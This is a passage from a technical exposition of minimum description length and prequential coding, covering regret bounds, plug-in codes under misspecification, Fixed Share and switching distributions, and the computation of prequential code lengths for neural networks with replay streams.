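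The approximation leaves out a constant that depends on the shape of the class. The regret of the NML code is exactly the logarithm of a sum, which was 3.22 in the four-day example. Grünwald interprets this sum as roughly the number of distributions we can distinguish with $n$ observations. With four tosses we can distinguish about three coin biases, and with 10,000 tosses about 126. Two classes with the same number of parameters can contain different numbers of distinguishable distributions, so parameter counts alone can mislead on short records.

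The formula also requires a smooth class, an estimate that stays away from the edges of the parameter range, and far fewer parameters than observations. Neural networks usually violate the last condition. The MNIST network whose weights would take 8.6 million bits has about 270,000 parameters, so for 60,000 labels the formula gives a learning overhead of about 2.1 million bits. The prequential code for the same labels took only 4,100 bits in total. A network's learning overhead therefore has to be measured rather than calculated from its parameter count.

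In 1986, Rissanen proved that within a smooth class nobody can do much better than $(k/2)\log n$. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, state a one-parameter version. Let the data be independent draws from the class member with parameter $\theta$, and let $Q$ be any code that assigns probabilities to sequences of every length. Then, for almost every $\theta$,

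$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_n)-\log Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)\right]}{\frac12\log n}\ge 1$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have total length zero on the parameter axis. Exceptions are possible because a code may favor particular values. For instance, suppose a mixture puts half its weight on the fair coin and spreads the rest uniformly. On fair tosses, its code length is at most 1 bit more than that of the fair-coin code, however long the sequence. On tosses of any other coin, it is at most 1 bit more than that of the uniform mixture. A code can keep its excess length bounded in this way at isolated values but not throughout an interval, however narrow.

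### Complexity without a penalty term

The two-part code penalizes complexity by sending a parameter, and NML does so by dividing by a sum. A prequential code has no separate complexity term, since its length is the total of the next-step losses. The $(k/2)\log n$ penalty arises because the learner's early forecasts are poor.

For the coin, we can follow this step by step. After $i$ tosses, the estimate of $\theta$ has an average squared error of about $\theta(1-\theta)/i$. An error of $\delta$ raises the expected loss on the next toss by about $\delta^2/(2\theta(1-\theta))$ nats. When we combine these, $\theta(1-\theta)$ cancels, leaving an expected excess of $1/(2i)$ nats, and adding up the steps gives

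$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{2i}\approx\frac12\ln n$$

The excess is about 0.07 bits on the 11th toss and 0.0007 bits on the 1,001st. About half of the total excess for 10,000 tosses comes from the first 100. For a model with $k$ parameters, the excess at step $i$ is roughly $k/(2i)$ nats.

This sum measures the excess over the true coin. The best coin in hindsight also fits some of the noise, so regret against it is larger by an average of half a nat (0.72 bits) per parameter.

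On 1, 1, 0, 1 the learner's regret is 1.08 bits, the unrounded difference between its 4.32 bits and the 3.25 bits of the best coin in hindsight. That coin saves only 0.75 bits against a fair coin's 4, less than the regret, so learning the bias didn't shorten the code. If three days in four continue to be wet, the learner needs 7.98 bits after eight days against the fair coin's 8, and 11.48 against 12 after twelve days, whatever order the days come in. If instead exactly half of 10,000 days are wet, the learner's code is 6.3 bits longer than the fair coin's, so the comparison correctly favors the fair coin.

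Comparing best fits in hindsight can never produce that last result, because the adjustable coin always fits at least as well. Grünwald says the prequential scheme protects against overfitting because it never tests an estimate on data used to compute it.

Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, quote two reasons Rissanen gave for treating the predictive code only as an approximation to the ideal code length. The estimator has an "inherent singularity" when it has seen almost no data, and the data must have an order. A stream already has an order, so only the singularity matters here, and it calls for some care at the start of the sequence.

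One fix is to add invented observations, as Laplace's rule does. Another is to forecast 1/2 until both outcomes have occurred and use raw frequencies afterwards. This takes 3.58 bits on 1, 1, 0, 1, but on a sequence where every outcome is the same, it takes one bit every day. A good total on one short sequence is therefore weak evidence that the start-up rule is sensible.

### When the truth lies outside the class

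So far the data have been tosses of a coin with some fixed bias. This assumes little about binary data, since any source of independent, identically distributed binary outcomes is equivalent to such a coin. For other kinds of data, the model class can easily exclude the true distribution, and then the plug-in code behaves differently from the other three codes.

Suppose a forecaster models daily temperatures as independent draws from a bell curve with an unknown centre and a variance fixed at 1. The temperatures really are independent, but their variance is $v$. After $i$ days, the plug-in forecaster centres the next forecast on the average so far. The mean squared distance between that average and the next temperature is $v(1+1/i)$, and the best fixed centre would give $v$. The log-loss in nats is half the squared distance plus a constant, so the expected excess on that day is

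$$\frac{v}{2i}$$

A Bayesian with a flat prior uses the same centre but widens the curve to variance $1+1/i$, to allow for uncertainty about the centre. The wider curve divides the squared distance by $1+1/i$, which exactly cancels the extra error. The only remaining cost is that of the widening itself:

$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac1i\right)$$

The Bayesian code's excess doesn't depend on $v$ and adds up to exactly $\frac12\ln n$ nats, while the plug-in code's excess adds up to about $\frac v2\ln n$ nats. With $v=9$ and 10,000 days, the excess is 63.5 bits for the plug-in code and 6.6 bits for the Bayesian code.

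Grünwald and de Rooij proved this pattern for one-parameter exponential families, which include coins, Poisson and geometric distributions, and bell curves with a fixed variance. For independent draws from an almost arbitrary source, the plug-in code's expected excess over the closest member of the family is

$$\frac c2\ln n+O(1),\qquad c=\frac{\text{variance of the data}}{\text{variance of the closest member}}$$

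The variances are those of the statistic whose average estimates the family's parameter. In these examples, that statistic is the observation itself. The theorem requires the source to have few extreme values (roughly, a finite fourth moment). Under similar conditions, the two-part, mixture and NML codes still have $c=1$.

The constant can also be smaller than 1. Grünwald and de Rooij give the example of a Poisson class and data in which every outcome is 4. The average is 4 from the first observation on, so the plug-in forecaster's estimate does not change after that. As a result, $c=0$ and the excess stops growing.

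A small $c$ distorts comparisons between classes. Suppose we compare Poisson distributions (variance 4) with geometric ones (variance 20) on counts with a mean of 4. If the source is Poisson, the geometric class has $c=0.2$, and with 100 observations it needs about 0.7 extra bits to learn its parameter, instead of the 3.3 bits needed when $c=1$. If the source is geometric, the Poisson class has $c=5$ and needs about 17 bits. The distortion favours the geometric class in both cases. In experiments by Grünwald and de Rooij on these two families, the error rate of model selection fell more slowly with sample size for the plug-in code than for the other codes.

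In the temperature example, a forecaster who knew the best centre but used a variance of 1 would lose about 4.2 bits a day compared with the true distribution, or about 42,000 bits over 10,000 days. The 57-bit difference between the plug-in and Bayesian codes is trivial by comparison. The constant $c$ can still change which class is preferred when samples are small or when two classes fit about equally well.

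How much the plug-in code's extra length matters also depends on the question. It is a fair penalty when comparing forecasters, because the plug-in forecasts were too narrow. It distorts a comparison of model classes, though, because it comes from the estimation rule and not from the class.

A cleverer estimate of the parameter doesn't help. Grünwald and Kotłowski show that, for essentially every one-parameter exponential family except the coin, any plug-in code has a leading constant above $\frac12$ for some sources outside the family. This holds as long as each forecast is itself a member of the family. The repair is to let the forecasts step slightly outside it, as the Bayesian's widened curve does. Their "slightly squashed" forecast after $n$ observations multiplies the plug-in probability of an outcome $x$ by

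$$\frac{1+\frac{1}{2n}\cdot\frac{(x-\hat\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}}{1+\frac{1}{2n}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the plug-in forecast. After 10 observations, this lowers the probability at the centre by about 5% and raises it by 38% at three standard deviations. It is as easy to compute as the original forecast and brings the excess back to $\frac12\ln n$.

The proofs cover one-parameter models and independent draws from a fixed source. A neural network that predicts with its current weights is also a plug-in forecaster, and its model class probably doesn't contain the true distribution either, but the theorems don't give a value of $c$ for it. When the source changes, each change point adds code length that the formula $\frac c2\ln n$ doesn't include.

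### Codes that need the sequence length

The NML figures above are all for four days. For two days, the best-fit probabilities add up to 2.5, and NML gives the sequence 1, 1 a probability of 0.400. For three days, NML gives the sequences 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1 a total probability of 0.397. Both totals are meant to be the probability that the first two days are wet, but they differ because the sum in the denominator depends on the length of the record.

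We could still derive next-day forecasts from NML by fixing a final day and adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. After a wet first day, the forecast of rain for the second is then 0.800 if the record ends there, 0.795 if it runs for one more day and 0.791 if it runs for two. The differences are small, but a forecast for the next day shouldn't depend on when the record will end. An open-ended stream also has no final day to put into the formula. Grünwald and Roos mention a hybrid, sequential NML, which normalises over the next outcome only and so doesn't need a final day.

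The two-part code has a similar difficulty, since the best spacing of its parameter list depends on $n$ and the sender chooses the parameter after seeing all the data. A forecaster can instead find a new shortest description at each step. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that such forecasts converge to the truth if the truth is one of countably many candidates. But their bounds on the total error are exponentially worse than those for a Bayesian mixture, and they show that the bounds are sharp.

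In a version of one of their examples, a machine either first fails on one of days 1 to 999 or never fails. All 1,000 hypotheses have equally long descriptions, and the machine in fact never fails. Every morning, the best explanation of "it fails today" is exactly as short as the best explanation of "it works today", so the two-part forecaster gives each outcome a probability of 50% and loses 999 bits in all. The mixture takes into account how many hypotheses still predict a working machine, and it loses $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

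Mixture and plug-in codes avoid this dependence on the length because they consist of next-step forecasts. Laplace's rule gives the sequence 1, 1 a probability of 1/3. It gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1/12 and 1, 1, 1 a probability of 1/4, which also add up to 1/3. If a fifth day is wet, the evaluator adds its loss of 0.58 bits to the earlier total of 4.32 bits and gets 4.91 bits, and the earlier losses do not change.

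## Code lengths when the source changes

The $(k/2)\log n$ excess code length is measured relative to the best single member of a model class. If the source changes partway through, even that member may forecast badly, so a learner can have low regret and still forecast badly. The meaning of low regret therefore depends on the comparator, the predictor or sequence of predictors that the evaluator chooses in hindsight and measures regret against.

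### Five hundred zeros, then five hundred ones

Suppose Laplace's rule forecasts a stream of 500 zeros followed by 500 ones. The zeros take about 9 bits in total. The rule then gives a 1 a probability of only 1/502, so the first 1 alone takes about another 9 bits. The probability rises with each 1 but is still only 500/1001 at the last item, so the rule does worse than a coin flip on all 500 ones. The ones take 995.7 bits, and the whole sequence takes 1,004.7.

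The best constant forecast in hindsight is 1/2, which takes exactly 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule takes 4.7 bits more, which is its regret against the best constant. On 1,000 binary items, this regret can never exceed 10 bits, whatever the data.

If the rule restarts from scratch after item 500, each half takes about 9 bits, for a total of 17.9. The receiver also has to know where the restart happens, and naming one of 999 possible positions takes about 10 more bits.

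| Forecaster | Code length (bits) | Regret against the best constant | Regret against the best constant for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1,004.7 | 4.7 | 1,004.7 |
| Laplace's rule, restarted once | 27.9 | −972.1 | 27.9 |
| Best constant | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Best constant for each half | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

Since order doesn't affect the total for Laplace's rule, every reordering of this sequence also takes 1,004.7 bits. That is close to the shortest possible code length for a random shuffle, because there are about $2^{994.7}$ ways to arrange 500 zeros and 500 ones, but it is about 977 bits too long for the ordered version. Regret against a constant predictor is 4.7 bits in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

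A switching comparator divides the sequence into segments and uses a different predictor in each. It needs a limit on the number of switches. With two predictors, one certain of 0 and the other certain of 1, a comparator that may switch at every item reproduces any binary sequence with no loss, so regret against it equals the learner's code length. György, Linder and Lugosi (2011) point out in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* that no forecaster can match such a comparator on all sequences.

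An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a segmentation can instead use adaptive regret, the largest excess loss over the best fixed predictor on any unbroken stretch of the data. Laplace's rule has adaptive regret of at least 995.7 bits on the example, because it loses that much on the second half, where the constant forecast "1" loses nothing. György and colleagues note that a forecaster's regret against a comparator with $C$ switches is at most $C+1$ times its adaptive regret, so a forecaster with low adaptive regret also does well against switching comparators.

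### What a change has to cost

Naming the restart position added 10 bits, and no cleverer code can avoid a cost of about that size. Consider a source with $m$ segments, each with its own $k$ unknown parameters, and with changes at unknown moments. Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, proved that the expected excess over the true process is at least about

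$$\frac{mk}{2}\log n+(m-1)\log n$$

for any code, for almost all parameter values and almost all positions of the changes. The first term is the usual learning cost, paid again in every segment. The second is $\log n$ for each change. Yamanishi, Sakurai and Kanazawa, in *Change Detection, Hypothesis Testing, and Data Compression*, restate the bound for a finite set of outcomes and a fixed number of changes, with $n$ large.

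Encoding a change position takes twice as many bits as encoding a parameter because the position has to be more precise. The extra code length from an imprecise parameter grows with the square of the error, so a list of about $\sqrt n$ values is fine enough. For a position, it grows in proportion to the error itself. When the earlier coin's probability of landing 1 drops from 0.8 to 0.2, each later toss coded with the old value adds 1.2 bits on average. Listing only every hundredth position would save 6.6 bits in encoding the position, but the nearest listed position could be 50 tosses away, which would add 60 bits on average. The list therefore has to contain a fixed fraction of all $n$ positions.

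For 1,000 items, one change and one parameter per segment, the formula gives 19.9 bits. The restarted Laplace code takes 27.9 bits because adding a whole count to each symbol wastes bits on segments that never vary. Adding half a count instead reduces the code length to 5.3 bits for each half of the sequence and 20.6 bits in total. The agreement between 20.6 and 19.9 is only a rough check, since Merhav's bound concerns averages over long sequences and typical parameter values.

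With a hundred parameters per segment, each extra segment adds about $51\log n$ to the code length, of which only $\log n$ is for locating the change and the rest is for relearning the parameters. Relearning accounts for most of the added length in all but very small models.

Choosing to restart at item 500 required having seen the whole sequence. Willems (1996), in *Coding for a binary independent piecewise-identically-distributed source*, constructed codes that process binary data item by item without knowing the length of the sequence or the number of changes. György and colleagues describe the general technique. Before each item, the forecaster runs a copy of the learner for every earlier point at which the current segment might have begun, with each copy trained only on the data since that point. The forecast is a weighted average of the copies' forecasts, with weights that depend on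 a prior over the changes and on how well each copy has predicted so far.

Willems showed that one version attains Merhav's $\log n$ bits per change. A second version needs less computation and storage. He could prove only that it adds at most $\tfrac32\log n$ bits per change, but the two performed almost identically in simulations. The main obstacle is computation, because the number of copies grows with every item. The total work therefore grows with the square of the length, and a million items would need about 500 billion updates. Shamir and Costello (2000), in *Asymptotically optimal low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources*, later reached the lower bound with a fixed amount of computation per item, provided the number of changes is bounded. György and colleagues reduce the work to order $n\log n$ for any learner, with a regret larger than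 the optimal order by a factor of $\log n$.

The extra bits needed to describe a change also limit false detections. Yamanishi and colleagues compare a code that keeps one model throughout with a code that switches to another model at a given position. Let $f$ be the number of extra bits the switching code uses to describe the switch. If no change occurred, the probability that the switching code is shorter is at most $2^{-f}$, the same bound as for any code being $f$ bits shorter than the code based on the true process. A real change becomes detectable once the new model has saved more than $f$ bits, which takes eight or nine tosses on average for the coin that drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

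### Fixed Share

Often the forecaster already has a set of predictors and only needs to decide which to trust at the moment. They could be several trained models or several weather services, and the literature calls them experts. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the standard method for this, Fixed Share. It keeps one weight per expert, starting at $1/K$ for each of $K$ experts, and has one setting, the switching rate $a$. For each item:

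1. **Predict.** The forecast is the average of the experts' forecasts, using the current weights: $p_t(y)=\sum_i w_t(i)\,p^i_t(y)$.
2. **Update.** When the outcome arrives, multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to it, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule: $v_t(i)=w_t(i)\,p^i_t(y_t)/p_t(y_t)$.
3. **Share.** Every expert gives up a fraction $a$ of its weight, which the other $K-1$ experts divide equally:

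$$w_{t+1}(i)=(1-a)\,v_t(i)+\frac{a}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_t(j)$$

With $a=0$ the third step does nothing, and Fixed Share becomes the ordinary Bayesian mixture, which does badly when the best expert changes. For example, a mixture for the 500/500 sequence could have a zero expert, which gives 0 a probability of 0.99 every day, and a one expert, which gives 1 a probability of 0.99. After 500 zeros, the weight on the one expert is about $10^{-998}$, and it needs the other 500 items to recover. The mixture's code length is 3,329 bits. Its regret against the better single expert is exactly zero, because each expert alone also takes 3,329 bits.

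The share step stops any weight from falling much below $a/(K-1)$. With $a=1/999$, the one expert still has a weight of 0.1% when the change comes:

| Item | Outcome | Weight on the one expert | Forecast probability of a 1 | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.02 |
| 501 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.51 |
| 502 | 1 | 9.2% | 10.0% | 3.32 |
| 503 | 1 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| 504 | 1 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 0.02 |

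The total code length for all 1,000 items is 26.9 bits. Someone who knew when to switch from the zero expert to the one expert would need 14.5 bits.

The guarantee behind this comes from treating Fixed Share as one large Bayesian mixture, whose members are sequences of experts rather than single experts. The prior over sequences picks the first expert with probability $1/K$. At each later item it keeps the same expert with probability $1-a$ and moves to any particular other expert with probability $a/(K-1)$. A comparator with $m$ blocks over $T$ items makes $m-1$ moves and stays put $T-m$ times, so its prior probability is

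$$\frac1K\left(\frac{a}{K-1}\right)^{m-1}(1-a)^{T-m}$$

A mixture's probability for the data is at least the prior probability of one member times the probability that member gives to the data. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$\text{regret}\le \ln K+(m-1)\ln\frac{K-1}{a}+(T-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-a}$$

in nats. The three terms are the cost of naming the first expert, the cost of each switch, and a small charge for every item on which the comparator doesn't switch. The bound holds for every data sequence and for every comparator with $m$ blocks at once. The algorithm never has to go through the $K^T$ expert sequences, because the share step does the summation with one weight per expert.

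For $K=2$, $T=1000$ and $m=2$, the bound is 8.6 nats (12.4 bits) at $a=1/999$, so the 26.9 bits above are almost exactly what the bound allows. There are 1,998 comparators with exactly one switch, and naming one takes 11 bits. Fixed Share therefore needs 1.4 bits more than a code that names the best comparator in advance. At $a=0.1$, the same formula gives 108 nats (156 bits). Nearly all of that comes from the third term, because Fixed Share moves a tenth of the weight away from the comparator's current expert at each of the 998 steps where the comparator doesn't switch.

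Setting the rate too low does less harm when changes are rare. With $a$ at one in a million, the bound is 14.5 nats, only 6 more than at the best rate. But the extra code length is added at every switch, so it adds up on a stream that changes every few dozen items.

### Choosing the switching rate

The best rate for the bound is $(m-1)/(T-1)$, so setting it requires knowing the number of changes and the length of the stream. Koolen and de Rooij stress that with a fixed rate, the regret also keeps growing after the last change, because the forecaster still allows for more switches. They describe several ways to avoid this.

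One option is to learn the switching rate. Before each item, "switch" or "no switch" is a binary outcome, so the forecaster can treat it as a coin of unknown bias and apply the half-count rule from the previous section. The resulting code is at most $\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln T$ nats longer than with the best fixed rate chosen in hindsight. Bousquet found in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* that, in general, tuning the rate automatically adds the same code length as estimating one coin's bias. The exact method needs a weight for every possible number of past switches, and its running time grows with the square of $T$. Running Fixed Share at about $\sqrt T$ well-chosen rates and mixing the results reduces the time to order $T^{1.5}$.

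Letting the rate fall over time is simpler, because nobody has to choose a rate. If the chance of a switch after item $i$ is about $1/i$, each switch adds at most about $\ln T$ nats to the code length. The regret still grows slowly when nothing changes, because the sum of $1/i$ grows without limit. Koolen and de Rooij therefore also analyse a rate that falls slightly faster than $1/i$, so that its sum is finite. The prior then gives positive probability to there being no more switches, and the bound depends on when the last switch happened rather than on $T$.

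For two experts and one change at item 500, the bounds compare as follows, in bits:

| Method | Stream ends at item 1,000 | Stream ends at item 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share, $a=0.1$ | 156 | 152,000 |
| Fixed Share, $a=1/999$ | 12.4 | 1,456 |
| Fixed Share, best rate for the length | 12.4 | 22.4 |
| Learned rate | 19.4 | 34.3 |
| Rate falling like $1/i$ | 23.4 | 43.3 |
| Rate falling slightly faster | 17.7 | 17.7 |

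The last three bounds are for a variant in which a switch may select the expert already in use, which adds one bit here. The falling rates do best when changes come early, but they gradually become too slow to react on a stream that keeps changing. For changes that come in bursts with long quiet stretches between them, Koolen and de Rooij suggest a prior on the lengths of the stretches. A straightforward implementation of this prior takes quadratic time.

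Recurring changes call for a different method. Suppose there are a thousand experts, and the best one alternates between a weekday expert and a weekend expert for a year. Fixed Share chooses anew among all thousand in each of the 104 blocks, so naming the experts contributes about 1,036 bits to its bound. Mixing Past Posteriors, which Koolen and de Rooij summarise, returns weight to experts that did well earlier. Its bound counts the bits for naming each distinct expert only once, about 20 bits for the two experts here. The switching times still add a term of order $\ln T$ per block.

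### Gradual drift

Fixed Share describes a slow change badly, because it has to approximate a slope by a staircase and pay for every step as if it were a jump to anywhere. When the experts have a natural order, such as coins with biases 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, a move to a neighbour is more plausible than a leap across the range. Koolen and de Rooij let weight spread along the line after every item. The probability of moving $\delta$ places is

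$$b^{|\delta|}\,\frac{1-b}{1+b}$$

for some $b$ between 0 and 1. Regret then depends on the total distance $d$ that the comparator travels, however many moves it takes:

$$\text{regret}\le T\ln\frac{1+b}{1-b}+d\ln\frac1b$$

Suppose a coin's probability of landing 1 rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 tosses, and the experts are the seven coins above. The comparator that always uses the nearest coin moves six places. If both methods start at the right coin, the drift bound with the best $b$ is 59 bits, and the Fixed Share bound with the best $a$ is 68. The Fixed Share bound is larger because each move must specify one of six other coins, while a move in the drift method specifies little more than a direction. Having only seven coins adds about 3 bits to either total. A forecaster who says 0.5 throughout loses about 90 bits compared with the true process, so tracking helps here, but only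 modestly.

A finer grid would follow the slope more closely but make the bound worse. With steps of 0.01, the comparator moves 60 places, and the bound rises to about 390 bits. The actual regret is probably much smaller, because the bound includes only one path through the grid, while the mixture's probability also includes all the neighbouring paths. Letting $b$ fall as $1/(i+1)$ removes the need to tune it, and the regret is then at most $(d+2)\ln(T+1)$ nats, or 80 bits for the coarse grid.

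### Experts that learn

In these examples, each expert's forecasts are constant or come from outside. When the experts learn from the data, we must also specify what each one has trained on to fully define a switching comparator. Laplace's rule, trained from the start of the 500/500 stream, assigns a low probability to a 1 just after the change, so switching to it there gains nothing. A copy that starts training at item 501 adapts within a few items.

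Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, compared experts trained only on the current segment with experts trained on all the data so far. They used artificial data with ten segments of 100 outcomes. Within each segment the values rise steadily, by either 0.1 or 0.3 per outcome, and each of the two experts suits one of these speeds. Experts trained only on the current segment had such smaller losses that the plots needed a logarithmic scale. Data from earlier segments misled the other experts about the current values.

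Fixed Share can't repair this because it has only each expert's actual forecast for each item, not the one the expert would have made after a restart. The direct remedy is to run a fresh copy of every expert from every possible starting point, as in Willems's codes, but this takes the same quadratic time. For experts that are hidden Markov models (models that track an unobserved state from step to step), Koolen and van Erven reset the experts' states inside the share step. This gives the same regret bounds as Fixed Share and, when the number of states is finite, a running time of the same order.

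Restarting isn't always better. If the data have one global pattern and the experts differ only in how quickly they learn it, each expert should train on all the data, and the forecaster should switch to whichever has learned the most so far.

### The catch-up phenomenon

The best forecaster can change over time even when the source does not. Suppose independent tosses of a coin each land 1 with probability 0.55. Always forecasting 0.5 loses 0.007 bits per toss compared with forecasting the true probability. Laplace's rule loses about $0.72/i$ bits after $i$ tosses, so it does worse than the constant forecast until about toss 100 and better afterwards. Its total loss stays higher until about toss 470, because it first has to make up for its early losses.

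Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij named this the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008). With the coin, the fair forecast is never more than about 1.6 bits ahead, which is less than the extra bits needed to encode a switch. The lead can be very large when one model has many more parameters than the other. Van Erven's *When Data Compression and Statistics Disagree* (2010) illustrates this with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which has 166,926 characters drawn from 84 symbols. A model that predicts each character from the one before it has 6,972 free parameters, and a model that uses the two preceding characters has 585,648.

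The smaller model is ahead by about 7,200 bits after 26,000 characters. From there on the larger model predicts better, but its total only draws level at around character 58,000. A Bayesian mixture of the two weights each model by its total so far, and at character 26,000 the larger model's weight is about $2^{-7200}$. The mixture therefore goes on forecasting like the smaller model for another 32,000 characters, while the larger one is doing better. Totals for the whole book are:

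| Code | Length (bits) |
|---|---|
| One preceding character | 603,906 |
| Two preceding characters | 554,494 |
| Bayesian mixture | 554,495 |
| Switch distribution | 546,698 |

The mixture's code is one bit longer than the better model's, which is within its guarantee. But the guarantee only compares the mixture with using a single model for the whole book, and a code that switches models partway is nearly 7,800 bits shorter than the better single model's.

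The switch distribution is a Bayesian mixture over switching schedules. Each schedule specifies which model to use first, when to switch, and which model to switch to. In van Erven's standard prior, the probability of having $m$ blocks is $2^{-m}$, the probability that the first switch is at item $t$ is $1/(t(t-1))$, and the choice of models is uniform. A single switch at character 26,000 therefore adds about 33 bits to the code length but saves 7,200. If the best schedule has no switches, the code is at most one bit longer than the ordinary mixture's, because half the prior goes to schedules that never switch. In the *Alice* example, the larger model already predicts slightly better on some short stretches before character 26,000, and the switch distribution also gains from these by switching back and forth.

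The algorithm is close to Fixed Share and takes time proportional to the number of models times the number of items. The main difference is that each model has two weights, one for schedules that may still switch and one for schedules that will not switch again, so the forecaster doesn't have to allow for switches forever. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the same method to combine neural classifiers trained with different learning rates, because an ordinary Bayesian mixture reacts slowly when the classifiers' relative performance changes.

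The catch-up phenomenon also affects model selection. If one of the candidate models generated the data, Bayesian selection and standard MDL selection typically find it given enough data, but in many settings their forecasts improve more slowly than the best possible rate, by a factor of order $\log n$. Other criteria, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), forecast at the best rate but may keep choosing an unnecessarily large model however much data arrives. Van Erven attributes the slower forecasts to the catch-up phenomenon and proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the switch distribution both finds the right model and attains the best possible rate for accumulated loss.

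The result depends on summing the loss over the whole sequence. For the loss at a single sample size, a 2005 theorem by Yang roughly implies that no method can have both properties when the model has a fixed number of parameters.

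## Computing the score for neural networks

A coin forecaster only has to update a count after each item, but a neural network learns by gradient descent over many passes through its data. If every forecast had to come from a network trained to convergence on all the earlier items, $n$ items would take $n$ training runs of growing length, or about as much computation as $n/2$ runs on the whole dataset. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, that is equivalent to 25,000 full runs. Bornschein and colleagues call this infeasible and compare four methods that need less computation.

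Methods that need less computation retrain less often or continue from earlier weights. Each method defines a different learner, and the summed log-loss is an exact code length for that learner. The sum is an approximation only when used to estimate what the network's architecture could achieve with unlimited computation.

### Training from scratch on growing blocks

Blier and Ollivier retrained only at a few points $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, each about twice as far along as the one before. For CIFAR-10 these were 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960, and then the end of the data. With $C$ classes, the code length is

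$$t_1\log C+\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}-\log p_{\hat\theta_s}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\hat\theta_s$ stands for the weights learned from the first $t_s$ items. The first ten labels get equal probabilities for all classes. A new network then trains on those ten images and predicts labels 11 to 20, another trains on the first 20 images and predicts labels 21 to 40, and so on. The training sets add up to 81,910 images, so the whole procedure takes only about 1.6 times as much computation as one ordinary run.

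The drawback is that forecasts come from an out-of-date network. The one that predicts image 40,000 was trained on only 20,480 images. For a simple model with $k$ parameters, the excess loss per item after $i$ items is about $k/(2i)$ nats. If the model doesn't update between items $m$ and $2m$, its excess loss on that block is about $k/2$ nats, which is 44% more than the $\frac k2\ln2$ it would have if it updated after every item. Blocks that grow by a quarter each time reduce the extra loss to 12%, but training takes as much computation as four or five full runs. Networks don't follow the $k/(2i)$ formula, but the trade-off is similar.

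Large networks also predict badly when they have seen little data. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network predicted better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, and switching between models helped here too. When the sender could pick the best of several models for each block, the code shrank from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Picking among copies of a single network, stopped after different numbers of training passes, gave 34,900 bits. The sender has to announce each choice before the block starts, but with ten stopping times and 13 blocks this takes only about 43 bits in total.

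### Fine-tuning and replay

At each block boundary, the learner can continue training the existing network on the enlarged dataset instead of starting again. This saves computation because the network already fits most of the data. Yang and colleagues computed code lengths this way in 2026, using 40 blocks of growing size, for 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

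Alternatively, the learner can update after every small batch of new items. One pass over the data is usually too little training for a network, so the learner also replays earlier items, which the protocol allows. The simplest way is to keep them in a buffer in memory and discard some if they don't all fit. Bornschein and colleagues found that smaller buffers gave significantly longer codes. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, discarding the oldest images worked much better than keeping a random sample. They suggest this is because random sampling keeps some images from ever entering the buffer, so the learner never replays them.

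"Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL" proposes replay streams, which leave the data on disk in its original order. The learner keeps $K$ readers, each with a position in the sequence. For every new item, each reader supplies the item at its position and moves forward by one. After step $t$, each reader jumps back to the beginning with probability $1/t$.

This makes every earlier item equally likely to come up. At step $t$, the probability that a reader last jumped back after step $s$ is

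$$\frac1s\cdot\frac{s}{s+1}\cdot\frac{s+1}{s+2}\cdots\frac{t-2}{t-1}=\frac1{t-1}$$

Such a reader is now at item $t-s$, so it is equally likely to be at any of the $t-1$ earlier items. The computer never has to fetch items from random places on the disk, which would be slow.

The learner makes about $K+1$ training steps per item on average, but it replays earlier items more often. By the end of a sequence of length $T$, it has replayed item $i$ about $K\ln(T/i)$ times. With $K=25$ readers and $T=50{,}000$ images, that is about 115 times for image 500 and two or three times for image 45,000.

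### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm keeps the network's weights $\theta$, a smoothed copy $\bar\theta$, and a single number $c$ that adjusts how confident the predictions are. Its 15 lines are:

1. Set $\theta$ to random starting weights, $\bar\theta=\theta$, $c=1$ and the total loss $L=0$. Put all $K$ readers at item 1.
2. For each item $t$ from 1 to $T$, do lines 3 to 13.
3. Predict $y_t$ from $x_t$ using $\bar\theta$ and $c$, and compute the loss $L_t=-\log p(y_t\mid x_t;\bar\theta,c)$.
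4. Add $L_t$ to $L$.
5. Change $c$ by one gradient step that reduces the loss on item $t$.
6. Change $\theta$ by one gradient step on item $t$, using a randomly altered copy of the image (a mirror image, for instance) and ignoring $c$.
7. Move the smoothed weights a little towards the current ones: $\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\bar\theta+\alpha\theta$.
8. For each reader $k$ from 1 to $K$, do lines 9 to 12.
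9. Take the item at the reader's position and move the reader forward by one.
10. Change $\theta$ by one gradient step on that item.
11. Update $\bar\theta$ as in line 7.
12. With probability $1/t$, send the reader back to item 1.
13. Go on to the next reader, or to line 14 after the last one.
14. Go on to the next item, or to line 15 after the last one.
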